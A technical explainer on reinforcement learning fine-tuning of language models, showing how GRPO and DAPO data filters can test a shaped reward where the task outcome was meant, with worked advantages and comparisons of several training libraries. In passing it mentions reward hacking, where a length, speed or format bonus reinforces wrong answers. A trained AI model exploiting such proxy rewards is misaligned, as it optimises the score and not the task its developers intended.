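# When a data filter tests the wrong signal in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

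## How a training run chooses its data, and how a filter can test the wrong signal

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a stage of language model training. The model writes many answers to a set of prompts, a program scores each answer, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of reasoning models use it mostly for mathematics and code, where a program can check an answer. In *GRPO++*, an overview of current practice, Wolfe calls this setting reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in contrast to training on scores from a model that has learned human preferences.

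A data filter removes much of what the model writes during such a run, so that text never affects the model's weights. The filter computes a number for an answer, or for a set of answers, and keeps only the data whose number meets a condition. Usually the number is a stand-in for something harder to measure. When the two don't match, the filter keeps data it should discard or discards data it should keep, and training continues without an error message. This fault is a metric-predicate mismatch, where the metric is the number and the predicate is the yes-or-no condition on it.

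### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of prompts. The model generates several complete responses, called rollouts, for each prompt, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. Group sizes vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 64 rollouts per question, while Olmo 3, according to Wolfe, trained on batches of 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each.

A verifier then marks every rollout right or wrong. For a mathematics problem, it may compare the final answer with a reference answer, and for a programming problem, it may run tests. The designers care about the outcome, meaning whether the rollout succeeds at the task as they define success. The verifier's mark only estimates the outcome, because a verifier can accept a wrong rollout (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative).

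The training reward is the number that the update uses. In the simplest runs, it equals the verifier's mark, 1 or 0. Designers often add shaping terms, which are bonuses or penalties for something other than success, such as length or format. In Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a training library, the total reward is a weighted sum of the reward functions the user supplies.

Next the trainer converts rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better a rollout's reward is than some baseline, and it sets the direction and size of the update. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced, does without that model and takes the baseline from the group:

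Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over all the rewards in its group. Every token of rollout i receives the same advantage Aᵢ. The optimizer makes tokens more likely if their rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If all eight rollouts in a group earn 0, the mean is 0, so every numerator is 0 and every advantage is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so trainers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Eight rewards of 1 also give advantages of 0. Generating such a group takes as much compute as generating any other, but the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. The original GRPO loss also penalizes drift from a reference model. That penalty is separate from the advantage, so it can still move the weights a little, but Hugging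 Face's trainer leaves it off by default.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how a group's contribution to the update depends on how many of its rollouts are right, when right rollouts earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0. If k of the G rollouts are right, the contribution is a direction pointing from the wrong rollouts toward the right ones, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G, which is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a group of eight, this multiplier is 0.5 when four rollouts are right, 0.33 when one is, and 0 when none or all are.

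Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, all G rollouts succeed or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 66% for a prompt it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B, and found that 44% of the prompts would yield no gradient at a group size of eight. Drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. Both figures are calculated from logged solve rates and would change as the model improved, but they explain why developers want to filter groups.

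The original GRPO procedure computes advantages directly from rewards. Some later systems add a filter between these two steps. The trainer discards groups that fail a condition and generates more until the batch is full. The most common version is the zero-variance filter, which drops any group whose members all have the same metric value.

With a reward of 1 or 0 and nothing else, it makes no difference whether that filter reads the verifier's marks or the training reward, since they are the same numbers. Shaping terms change this. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained small models on a reward with a length penalty:

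r = outcome − λ · min(length/512, 1)

The outcome is 1 or 0, the length is in characters, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take four wrong answers of different lengths, with λ at 0.3:

| Length | Outcome | Training reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 0 | −0.075 | +1.34 |
| 256 | 0 | −0.150 | +0.45 |
| 384 | 0 | −0.225 | −0.45 |
| 512 | 0 | −0.300 | −1.34 |

All four rollouts failed, yet the group still produces an update, and that update favors the shortest failure. In a group of two right and two wrong answers with no length penalty, each right answer would get an advantage of +1. The 128-character wrong answer gets a larger advantage than that.

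Reducing the penalty doesn't help. With λ at 0.03, the rewards in the table and their standard deviation all shrink tenfold, so the advantages don't change. Wang (2026) proved the general version in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, while studying agents that earned a bonus for predicting their next observation. When every rollout in a group fails, the coefficient on the shaping term cancels out of the advantage, provided that the shaping term accounts for most of the spread in the group's rewards.

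### The three parts of a filter

Any filter of this kind consists of a metric, a way of aggregating it, and a condition. The metric is the quantity the filter uses for each rollout, such as the verifier's mark, the training reward or the score of a separate judge model. Aggregation turns those values into one number for each item the filter will keep or drop. A filter on single rollouts needs no aggregation. A filter on groups may take the mean or the spread; the mean of a verifier's marks is the pass rate. The condition tests whether the resulting number is, for example, above a threshold, within a band or different from zero.

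Two filters can both use rewards but select different data. AgentScope's *trinity.buffer.operators.filters.reward_filter module*, a reference page for training code, lists one class that filters rollouts by their reward and another that filters by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, each with a threshold. If rewards are 1 or 0, a threshold on each rollout's reward can separate right answers from wrong ones. A threshold on the standard deviation separates groups with mixed rewards from groups with identical rewards, so it lets many wrong answers through, as it should.

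The metric is the easiest of the three parts to get wrong without noticing. The aggregation and the condition are visible in the filter's own code or settings, but the metric is typically computed at an earlier stage. Both AgentScope classes use a reward that is already in the stored record, so you can't tell from the filter whether that reward includes a length penalty. A filter on "total reward" could also read different quantities under PPO and GRPO. The standard practice in PPO, as Shao and colleagues describe it, is to subtract the drift penalty from the reward, while GRPO includes it in the loss instead.

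Relying on field names is no safer. In an example from the documentation of OpenRLHF, another training library, the reward function returns the same number as both "rewards" and "scores", so a filter would behave the same on either field. If a developer later added a format bonus to only one field, the filter's results would depend on which field it used, even though the filter itself had not changed.

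### Mismatch and its two errors

Let D be the set of items that a run generates, whether rollouts or groups. Write m for the metric that the filter reads, s for the signal that its designers meant it to test, a for the aggregation and P for the condition. The filter keeps one set, and its designers intended another:

K(m) = all items x in D for which P(a(m, x)) is true

K(s) = all items x in D for which P(a(s, x)) is true

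A mismatch is any case in which K(m) and K(s) differ. Both use the same aggregation and condition, so the difference comes entirely from the metric.

The mismatch between K(m) and K(s) takes two forms. In the first, the filter keeps data it should drop, which are the items in K(m) but outside K(s). The four wrong answers in the table are an example, if the designers wanted only groups with both successes and failures and the filter tests the training reward. In the second, the filter drops items that are in K(s) but outside K(m), though it should keep them. Suppose a developer wants to keep the right answers and uses Yu's reward, again with λ at 0.3, to select single rollouts that score at least 0.8. A right answer of 256 characters scores 0.85 and is kept. The filter drops one of 512 characters, which scores 0.70, along with every other right answer longer than 341 characters. No wrong answer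 gets in, so a spot check of the kept data would find nothing wrong, but the data now favors short solutions and perhaps the easier problems that have them.

Two signals can differ numerically without causing a mismatch. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* includes a configuration that rescales rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1. A zero-variance filter gives the same result before and after rescaling, because identical rewards stay identical. A threshold such as "keep rollouts that score at least 0" gives different results, because it keeps everything on the old scale and only the right answers on the new one. The same configuration also penalizes overlong responses, which can change a zero-variance filter's choices, depending on whether the filter reads rewards before or after the trainer applies the penalty.

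Whether the definition applies also depends on the data. Suppose that in one batch, the answers within each unanimous group (all right or all wrong) have the same length. A zero-variance filter would then keep the same groups whether it tested Yu's shaped reward or the outcome. A pipeline can therefore pass a small test and go wrong later, when the model's outputs change.

How much harm either error does depends on how the data is used afterward. With a bare right-or-wrong reward, a unanimous group that slips through has zero advantage and only takes up a place in the batch. Yu notes that setting such a group's advantages to zero changes nothing, because they are already zero, whereas deleting the group and generating a replacement changes which prompts the model trains on. With a shaped reward, the same group produces a full-sized update toward something other than the task. Errors do even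 more harm in rejection sampling, where the trainer generates several samples, keeps those that meet a condition and teaches the model to imitate them, including any wrong samples that get through.

The term "metric-predicate mismatch" comes from Yu's preprint, dated August 2026, and is not established. Exact-phrase searches of the web and arXiv found no other use. Yu applies it only to group filters that test a shaped score instead of the task outcome, and does not claim to have discovered the underlying amplification, which Wang and others had already described. The definition above is wider, covering any metric, aggregation or condition. The wider usage seems worthwhile because the same fault appears in pipelines that do not use GRPO.

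### The purpose of the filter decides which signal is right

K(s) requires an intended signal, and no metric is the intended one in every pipeline. People filter groups for at least two reasons that are easy to run together. One is to stop spending updates on groups that have no gradient. Whether a group has a gradient depends on the training reward, shaping terms included, so the training reward is the correct thing to read. The other is to remove groups that teach nothing about the task, because they contain no contrast between success and failure. That depends on the outcome. Under Yu's reward, a zero-variance filter should treat four kinds of group as follows:

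| Group | Drop if the aim is to remove groups with no gradient? | Drop if the aim is to remove groups with no task contrast? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All wrong, equal lengths | Yes | Yes |
| All wrong, different lengths | No | Yes |
| All right, different lengths | No | Yes |
| Some right, some wrong | No | No |

The two aims agree on the top and bottom rows, which are the only rows that matter when the reward has no shaping terms. This is probably why one justification came to be used for both. *DAPO* (2025), the paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that added such a filter to GRPO, gives zero gradients as its reason for dropping groups. But its filter counts right answers, and its reward includes a penalty on overlong responses. The filter therefore drops a group whose answers are all right even when only some of them incur the penalty, although that group would have a gradient.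 Dropping it is a small error by the stated reason, but sensible given the task.

Whether a filter should drop the groups in the row of right answers with different lengths is debatable. A designer who added the length penalty to make correct solutions shorter may want to keep them, since they show the model a longer and a shorter way to succeed. A filter on the outcome discards them, so the penalty works only within mixed groups. There is less reason to keep the wrong answers in the row above, because hardly anyone wants to train a model to give shorter wrong answers. A zero-spread test on either the outcome or Yu's shaped reward can't keep the all-right groups while dropping the all-wrong ones. It could do so on a metric that applies the length penalty only to right answers, because a group of wrong answers would then have no spread, whatever their lengths.

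Monitoring tools can have the same problem. Hugging Face's trainer logs the fraction of samples whose group has zero spread in reward. According to the documentation, zero spread indicates that all the answers are correct or all are incorrect. This holds when the reward depends only on correctness. Under a length penalty, the four failures in the earlier table would not count toward the fraction, because their different lengths give them different rewards. A developer watching the fraction could wrongly conclude that groups with all-correct or all-incorrect answers were rare.

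### A wrong filter and a wrong reward

A filter that tests the wrong signal is a different fault from a badly specified reward, though the symptoms can look alike. Shao and colleagues divide a training method into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm that converts rewards into a coefficient for each rollout. The coefficient determines the strength and direction of the update. A filter acts on the data source by selecting which rollouts reach the update, and the reward then determines how the update uses them.

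A filter can therefore be wrong even when the reward it uses is right. In the example with the threshold of 0.8, every right answer earns more than every wrong one, and shorter right answers earn more than longer ones, which may be just what the designers want. The mistake is using that reward, with that threshold, to test whether an answer is correct.

In one comparison, Yu changed only the filter's metric and kept the model, data, reward and trainer fixed. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems ended at 16.0% when the filter used the shaped score and 76.3% when it used the outcome, from one run of each. That shows how much the metric alone can matter. But in Yu's other runs the model also collapsed with no filter at all, so the reward could already cause collapse when combined with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Filtering on the outcome prevented this, but filtering on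 the shaped score did not. It seems fair to say that the pipeline had both a bad reward for its algorithm and a mismatched filter.

The distinction matters for repairs. Someone who blames the reward will naturally try a smaller length penalty, but this leaves the advantages unchanged in a group where every response fails. If the reward and the filter both rely on a verifier's marks, a faulty verifier can cause both problems, and correcting the marks for only one would leave the other unchanged.

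This problem resembles Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Yu relates the mismatch to research on reward hacking, where optimizing an imperfect proxy can lower true performance, and considers it a narrower failure. The timing also differs. Under Goodhart's law, the proxy tracks the goal tolerably well until something optimizes it, whereas a mismatched filter can select the wrong data in the first batch, before any weight has changed. Optimization pressure may follow, and its strength depends on the filter. In rejection sampling, the model learns to imitate whatever passed, so traits that raise the metric become more common from one round to the next, much as the law would predict. A filter on group spread adds hardly any pressure, since no rollout earns a higher reward for making its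 group more varied. The training reward drives the optimization, and the filter's metric determines which groups contribute to it.

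## Group filters in GRPO and DAPO: accuracy or total reward

The best-known zero-variance filter comes from *DAPO*, which pairs it with a penalty on long answers. The filter counts correct answers, and the penalty changes the reward. Anyone who reimplements both has to choose whether the filter uses accuracy or total reward, and the training libraries that offer such a filter differ on this.

The filter's name in *DAPO* is dynamic sampling. The trainer generates G responses to each prompt (16 in the published runs), compares every final answer with the reference answer, and keeps the group if

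0 < number of right answers < G

DAPO keeps sampling until the batch holds 512 groups that pass the filter, and only then computes advantages. The developers added this step because the share of prompts with only right answers kept rising during training, so fewer prompts contributed to each update and the updates became noisier.

In the same recipe, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A length term then lowers the reward of very long responses. With the published settings, for a response of n tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the length term is:

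- 0, if n is at most 16,384
- −(n − 16,384)/4,096, if n is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1, if n is above 20,480

Generation stops at 20,480 tokens. A flat penalty for every response that hits the limit can punish sound reasoning just for its length, and the developers found that this noise disrupted training. They used the sloping penalty to soften the signal while still discouraging very long responses.

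With these numbers, a right answer never scores below 0 and a wrong one never scores above −1. Every group that contains both therefore has unequal rewards, so a filter on total reward keeps every group that an accuracy filter keeps. The only other groups it keeps are those whose answers are all right or all wrong but received different length penalties.

In verl, the open-source library that the *DAPO* team trained with, the choice between accuracy and total reward is one line of configuration. The example in verl's *Recipe* (2025) sets `metric: acc`, and a comment on the same line lists `score`, `seq_reward` and `seq_final_reward` as alternatives. The filter removes any group whose members all have the same value of the chosen metric. The recipe also includes the line `reward += overlong_reward`, which adds the length penalty to the reward. It doesn't define the alternative metrics, but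 their names suggest that `seq_reward` and `seq_final_reward` are totals for a whole response, including the penalty. `score` could be the value before or after the penalty. Replacing `acc` with one of the totals changes which groups the model trains on.

According to the recipe's text, the penalty starts at the maximum response length, which is 20,480 tokens in the example. But the code subtracts the buffer first, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens, as in *DAPO*. A reader who relies on the text could therefore also mispredict the effect.

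### Eight right answers, one of them long

A group might contain eight right answers. Seven stay within 16,384 tokens and earn 1 each. The eighth has 17,408 tokens, 1,024 over that threshold, so it loses 1,024/4,096 = 0.25 and earns 0.75.

An accuracy filter finds eight right answers out of eight and drops the group. A filter on total reward finds two different values and keeps it. The mean reward is 0.96875 and the population standard deviation is 0.08268, so the advantages are:

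Each shorter answer: (1 − 0.96875) / 0.08268 = +0.378

The long answer: (0.75 − 0.96875) / 0.08268 = −2.646

A group of seven right answers and one wrong answer gives the same advantages. As with Yu's penalty, the size of the gap cancels out, and with only two distinct rewards, the advantages depend only on how many rollouts get each one. An answer of 16,385 tokens, one token over the threshold, would lose about 0.0002 of reward and still get an advantage of −2.646. The small constant in the denominator reduces the effect, but a trainer that adds 0.0001 would still give that answer about −1.2.

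The same long answer gets a very different advantage when the group contains a wrong answer. In each group below, one right answer has 17,408 tokens and every other answer, right or wrong, is short enough to avoid the penalty.

| Group of eight | Shorter right answers | Long right answer | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 right | +0.378 | −2.646 | none |
| 7 right, 1 wrong | +0.430 | +0.048 | −2.625 |
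| 4 right, 4 wrong | +1.061 | +0.804 | −0.997 |

The long answer earns 0.75 in all three groups. In the two mixed groups, the optimizer makes it more likely, though less so than the shorter right answers, which seems appropriate for a mild penalty. In the unanimous group, the optimizer makes it less likely, as strongly as it would a lone wrong answer. *DAPO* also averages its loss over tokens instead of over responses, so the longest answer in the group has the most weight. The update would make all 17,408 tokens of successful reasoning less likely because the last 1,024 exceeded the length at which the penalty starts.

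### Groups with no right answers, and trainers that don't divide

The arithmetic is the same for eight wrong answers. Suppose seven of them have 17,408 tokens and receive a reward of −1.25, while one is short enough to avoid the length penalty and receives −1. The short answer gets an advantage of +2.646, the same as the only right answer in a group of eight would get. Under a filter on total reward, *DAPO*'s penalty can therefore favor short wrong answers, as Yu's did.

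Format bonuses do the same thing. If all eight answers in a group are wrong but one has its final answer in the required box, any bonus for the box, however small, gives that answer an advantage of +2.646. Ai2's *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the documentation of a trainer in its open-instruct library, warns against adding a format reward directly to the correctness reward for this reason. Its example is a wrong response of about 8,000 tokens that GRPO makes more likely because the format is right. Ai2 saw response lengths on unsolved prompts fluctuate so much that training became unstable. The option to add the two rewards is off by default.

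Some trainers subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, a variant known as Dr. GRPO. This keeps the length penalty in its intended proportion to correctness. In the group of eight right answers, the shorter ones get +0.031 and the long one gets −0.219. If the long answer had been an ordinary wrong one instead, the advantages would have been eight times as large, at +0.25 and −1.75. In the all-wrong group, the lone short answer gets +0.219, which still reinforces a wrong answer, but a lone right answer would get +1.75.

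Leaving out the division has a drawback, though. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for making the right call and another for using the right format. Averaged over five runs, 76% of the model's test outputs had the right format with the division, and none did without it. Accuracy was about the same (30.2% and 29.3%). The variant without the division preserves the ratio between the rewards, so the model may not learn an objective if that ratio makes its signal weak.

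### What the training libraries test

OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* describes the cleanest separation of accuracy from total reward. A reward function returns `rewards`, which the trainer uses to compute advantages, and `scores`, which the filter reads. A developer can subtract a length penalty from `rewards` and leave `scores` to record only whether the answer is right, but the interface can't enforce this. OpenRLHF also has a built-in overlong penalty in the style of *DAPO*, and the guide doesn't specify whether that penalty changes `scores` as well. The filter keeps samples whose scores fall in a range instead of testing for spread, and range filters have separate problems with the metric's scale.

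NVIDIA's NeMo RL has no such setting for the metric. It computes the standard deviation of each group's rewards and keeps the groups where it is above zero. Overlong shaping is a separate option, and the walkthrough doesn't list it among the steps of dynamic sampling. The group of eight right answers passes only if shaping is applied before the filter, and the documentation doesn't specify the order.

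The order matters even more with NeMo RL's reward scaling, which clamps every reward to the range 0 to 1 before stretching it. If the trainer subtracted the length penalty before scaling, clamping would raise a penalized wrong answer from −0.25 to 0, the same reward as every other wrong answer. All-wrong groups would lose their spread, while all-right groups, with rewards of 1 and 0.75, would keep theirs. Subtracting the penalty after scaling would preserve the spread in both kinds of group, so the order would change which groups the filter keeps.

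NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, the trainer's code reference, describes a guard against a smaller problem. Computers round decimal fractions, so eight identical rewards can produce a standard deviation slightly above zero, and a strict test would then keep a group that has no reward differences to learn from. The guard compares the rewards directly and drops the group if they are all equal. Hugging Face's trainer uses a tolerance instead. In the code reproduced on NVIDIA's *GDPO* project page, it adds up the weighted rewards and flags a group as having zero spread if their standard deviation is close enough to zero. Both methods handle rounding errors, but neither helps with the long answer, whose reward really is different.

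The same reference page describes a second length penalty, which NeMo RL applies while it processes finished rollouts from NeMo-Gym, a companion toolkit of training environments. This happens before the trainer computes group statistics, so the spread test presumably uses the penalized reward. The trainer stops with an error if someone sets this penalty without NeMo-Gym, because the run would otherwise train on unpenalized rewards without warning.

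The prime-rl library filters on the advantage, which it computes from the reward. According to Prime Intellect, which develops the library, the trainer subtracts any length penalty from the reward, subtracts the group's mean, and discards samples whose advantage is zero. By default it then collects replacements. Unusually, the trainer scales the length penalty by the group's pass rate. In a group with no right answers the pass rate is 0, so the penalty should vanish, leaving equal rewards and zero advantages for the filter to remove. In a group where every answer is right, the penalty applies in full. Because it depends on token counts, which rarely tie, nearly every such group will survive the filter. By default, prime-rl also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so these groups produce updates in proportion to the penalty.

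Prime-rl also lets a developer reject any group whose advantages all fall within a given range. With rewards of 1 and 0, a mixed group always contains an advantage of at least 0.5 in absolute value, whereas the eight right answers produce +0.031 and −0.219. A range of −0.25 to 0.25 would reject that group and keep the mixed ones. This works only because prime-rl does not divide advantages by the standard deviation. Division would give the eight right answers the same advantages as seven right and one wrong, so no range could separate the two groups.

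Ai2's trainer skips groups whose scores have zero standard deviation. Its documentation, like Hugging Face's, equates zero standard deviation with prompts that the model solved every time or never. But the scores the trainer logs combine a reward model's rating with other rewards, including one for format.

The word "score" means different things in these libraries. In OpenRLHF it is the number used for filtering, usually between 0 and 1. In Ai2's code it is the combined reward. In verl it is an alternative to accuracy, but it isn't defined. A developer who moves a configuration from one library to another could therefore filter on a different metric while still calling it "score".

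| Library | What the filter tests | Group of eight right answers, one overlong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| verl | Spread in a metric the user names | Dropped with `acc`, kept with a total that includes the penalty |
| OpenRLHF | Whether `scores` fall in a range | Depends on what the reward function returns |
| NVIDIA NeMo RL | Spread in reward | Kept if shaping comes first |
| Prime Intellect prime-rl | Nonzero advantage after any penalty | Kept if its length penalty is on |
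| Ai2 open-instruct | Spread in combined score | Kept if the score has a length term |

PSRL, a smaller framework, also makes accuracy the default metric in its guide to *DAPO*.

In August 2025, Hecate0821 (2025), in *[trainer] feat* proposed adding dynamic sampling to verl's main trainer, but the proposal mixes up several of these tests. According to the description, the change removes samples with an accuracy of 0 or 1, but the description later names reward variance as the main filtering metric. The example metric is `seq_reward`, and the example code applies a third test, which keeps a group if some of its values are positive and others are zero or negative.

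With *DAPO*'s rewards, this sign test happens to work. The filter drops the eight right answers because their rewards are all positive, and it drops eight wrong answers because theirs are all negative. The one exception is a right answer that uses all 20,480 tokens, which earns exactly 0. A suitable condition can thus make up for an unsuitable metric, but only under one reward scale. If wrong answers earn 0 and good formatting adds 0.1, a group of failures with mixed formatting has both positive and zero rewards, so it passes the test.

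### When total reward is the better metric

Filtering on total reward can be reasonable if the designers want short answers for their own sake, because all-right groups are then useful. An accuracy filter discards more of these groups as training goes on, because a better model produces more of them. In the mixed groups that remain, the length penalty may have little effect. For example, the long answer in the last row of the earlier table still had an advantage of +0.804.

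The accuracy filter is also hard to defend on efficiency alone. Discarding eight long responses that would have produced a gradient doesn't recover the compute used to generate them. The better defense is that the gradient would train the model on the wrong thing or be too large.

For all-right groups, the strength of that defense depends on the penalty's purpose. *DAPO* introduced its penalty to make the signal from overlong responses less noisy. A filter that lets a deduction of 0.25 give a correct response the same advantage as a wrong answer works against that aim, so accuracy is the right metric for that recipe.

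A team that does want brevity still needs to exclude groups in which every rollout failed. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this in its filter. They trained diffusion language models, which fill in several tokens at a time, with one reward for correctness and another for speed, measured as the average number of tokens per forward pass. Their filter accepts a prompt if the fastest and slowest rollouts differ by at least a set amount and at least one rollout is correct. They added the second condition because the speed reward alone determines the ranking in an all-wrong group, which they say often leads to reward hacking.

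This filter keeps a group whose answers are all correct but vary in speed, which is right for a project about speed. But it drops a group of correct and incorrect answers that all decode at about the same speed, even though the model could learn correctness from it. The filter could avoid that loss by keeping any group that has at least one correct answer and varies in either correctness or speed. Hu and colleagues found that training on grade-school mathematics was slower without the filter and eventually collapsed. They removed the whole filter, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit came from requiring a correct answer.

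The other option is to change the reward. Liu and colleagues studied a length reward that a response earns only if its answer is right. A right answer within the limit earns 2, a right answer over the limit earns 1, and a wrong answer of any length earns 0. Under that reward, a zero-variance filter on the total drops every all-wrong group. It keeps every group with both right and wrong answers, as well as all-right groups with responses both within and over the limit.

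They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, accuracy was 50.2% with the ordinary length reward and 53.3% with the conditional one on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for secondary-school students. Answers also became much longer, with the share over the limit rising from 2.1% to 29.2%. Cutting the weight of the ordinary length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had barely changed that share. These runs also used *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling, but the paper's main description of the setup doesn't name the filter's metric.

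Without the condition, responses can also have equal total rewards when some are right and others wrong. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a response within the length limit earns 1. Two right answers over the limit and one wrong answer within it then each total 1, so a filter on total reward drops the group even though it contains both successes and failures. This is the reverse of the error with eight right answers. It can't happen under *DAPO*'s rewards, because the length penalty is smaller than the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers.

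Liu and colleagues' main proposal, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), addresses this loss of information. It computes a separate group advantage for each reward, adds them, and normalizes the sums across the whole batch. Liu and colleagues give the totals of 1, 1 and 1 as a case where GRPO gets zero advantages and GDPO doesn't. Each reward does produce nonzero advantages, +0.577, +0.577 and −1.155 for correctness and the same numbers with opposite signs for length. With equal weights, however, these add up to zero for every answer, as they always do for two yes-or-no rewards with a constant total. With unequal weights or more than two rewards, the sums usually differ from zero, and GDPO recovers some of the information lost in the total.

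Separate normalization doesn't fix the all-wrong group either. The correctness rewards in that group are all equal, so they contribute nothing, while the length reward gets a full-sized advantage. The length reward also gets one in mixed groups, however small its raw value was. This makes the choice of filter matter more, which may be why Hu and colleagues, who normalize in the same way, chose to require a right answer.

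### Training on unanimous groups instead of dropping them

Both filters are based on the assumption that a model can't learn about correctness from a group whose responses are all correct or all wrong. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon et al., 2025) disputes this. Such groups made up roughly 30% to 99% of each batch in the paper's runs, and generating responses took about half the time in each training step, so much of the compute went into data that GRPO couldn't use.

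Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups to GRPO and gives unanimous groups an advantage based on the verifier's mark alone. If every answer is right, all tokens get a positive advantage, and if every answer is wrong, none gets a positive one. The size varies by token and depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. With H as the entropy at a token and α as a scaling factor:

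All right: advantage = α · H

All wrong: advantage = −α · (highest H in the response − H)

High-entropy tokens get the largest rewards in right answers and the smallest penalties in wrong ones. Le and colleagues reason that these tokens tend to occur where lines of reasoning branch. The method therefore reinforces the choices that led to right answers, while the small penalties after wrong answers let the model try those branches again.

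Across six mathematics benchmarks, RL-ZVP beat plain GRPO by an average of 2.84 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 5.15 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. For the larger model, the six published accuracies average 49.9% for GRPO, 49.6% for GRPO with dynamic sampling and 55.1% for RL-ZVP. All three took the same number of gradient steps, but dynamic sampling needed 5.3 times as many rollouts. For the smaller model, the averages were 31.1%, 32.9% and 33.9% in the same order, and dynamic sampling was ahead on two of the six benchmarks.

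A later paper, *Beyond Entropy* (2026), argues that entropy is a poor guide to which tokens deserve credit and proposes a different token-level signal. In one experiment that used only groups with zero advantage for training, its method did better than RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average. This suggests that the choice of signal matters in these groups, which Le and colleagues' main comparison doesn't isolate.

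These results don't support a filter on total reward, because the two kinds of method both keep unanimous groups but train the model on them differently. Given the eight right answers, RL-ZVP would reinforce all of them because they are right, while GRPO on the total reward would discourage the long one. Given eight wrong answers of different lengths, RL-ZVP would discourage all of them, while GRPO on the total reward would reinforce the shortest.

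RL-ZVP's own test could also use the wrong signal. It treats a group as unanimous when the group's rewards have a standard deviation of zero. Le and colleagues calculate those rewards by checking answers, so the test is sound in their runs. If a developer added a length penalty to the same rewards, unanimous groups with varied lengths would fail the test and go to ordinary GRPO, which would train the model on the differences in length.

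### What published runs show about the choice

*DAPO* reports that adding dynamic sampling, the last of its techniques, raised the score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. When verl's developers reproduced the recipe with the same kind of model, they got 52% with dynamic sampling and 50% without it. They list only one run for each, and two percentage points is less than one of the test's 30 problems, so a second pair of runs could plausibly reverse the order. Le and colleagues also found little gain from filtering in their larger model when they compared results at an equal number of steps. The benefit of an accuracy filter over no filter is therefore less certain than its popularity suggests.

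None of these results compares an accuracy filter with a filter on total reward. Yu's pair of runs did, but the danger may be smaller with *DAPO*'s recipe. Yu's penalty begins with the first character, so almost any two answers differ in reward, whereas *DAPO*'s begins after 16,384 tokens. If 1% of the responses to a prompt exceed that length, about 15% of its groups of 16 contain at least one of them, and if 5% exceed it, 56% of the groups do. For a model that seldom writes such long responses, the two metrics would select nearly the same groups.

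The risk is greatest on hard data. When Le and colleagues began training their larger model, it solved only about 2% of the problems in each batch, so dynamic sampling had to generate around 50 times as many responses to fill a batch with mixed groups. In verl's example configuration, the trainer stops with an error if it still has too few mixed groups after ten rounds of generation. Switching the metric from accuracy to total reward could prevent that error, because groups of failed responses with different lengths would pass the filter. The batches would then fill quickly, but with groups that reward shorter failures.

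A brief search found no bug reports of that switch and no test of the two metrics under *DAPO*'s own penalty. The lack of bug reports is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, because a run with the wrong metric finishes without an error. It would be simple to test this in verl by training with `acc` and with `seq_reward`, using several random seeds for each, and recording how many of the kept groups were unanimous.

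## Difficulty filters: pass rates on the wrong scale or from the wrong model

A zero-variance filter drops only the groups whose attempts are all correct or all incorrect. Some developers also drop nearly unanimous groups, so that the model trains mostly on prompts it solves about half the time. This requires knowing the pass rate, not just checking whether results vary, so there are more ways to get it wrong. The pass rate can be on the wrong scale, describe a different model or come from too few attempts.

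### Why developers aim for one half

If a model solves a prompt with probability p and the reward is 1 or 0, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The multiplier that Bay and Yearick derived for a group's update is the square root of this variance, so GRPO makes its largest updates on prompts that the model solves half the time. The peak is broad, however, and the multiplier is still 92% of its maximum at a pass rate of 0.3 and 60% at 0.1.

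Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) offer a second argument in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They consider the best possible model under a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model. They compare the two models on a given prompt using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They state that this divergence is always at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), a bound that is highest when the pass rate p is one half.

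That holds only as an approximation for large β. Their exact expression for the distance is

log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

With p = 0.5 and β = 1, this comes to 0.120, below the supposed minimum of 0.125. A weaker penalty also moves the peak toward hard prompts. At β = 0.1, the distance is greatest at a pass rate of about 0.1, which makes sense because a model has the most room to improve on prompts it rarely solves. The argument for a pass rate of one half therefore depends on the size of a single update, not on how much the model could eventually learn from the prompt.

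### Filtering on the current model's pass rate

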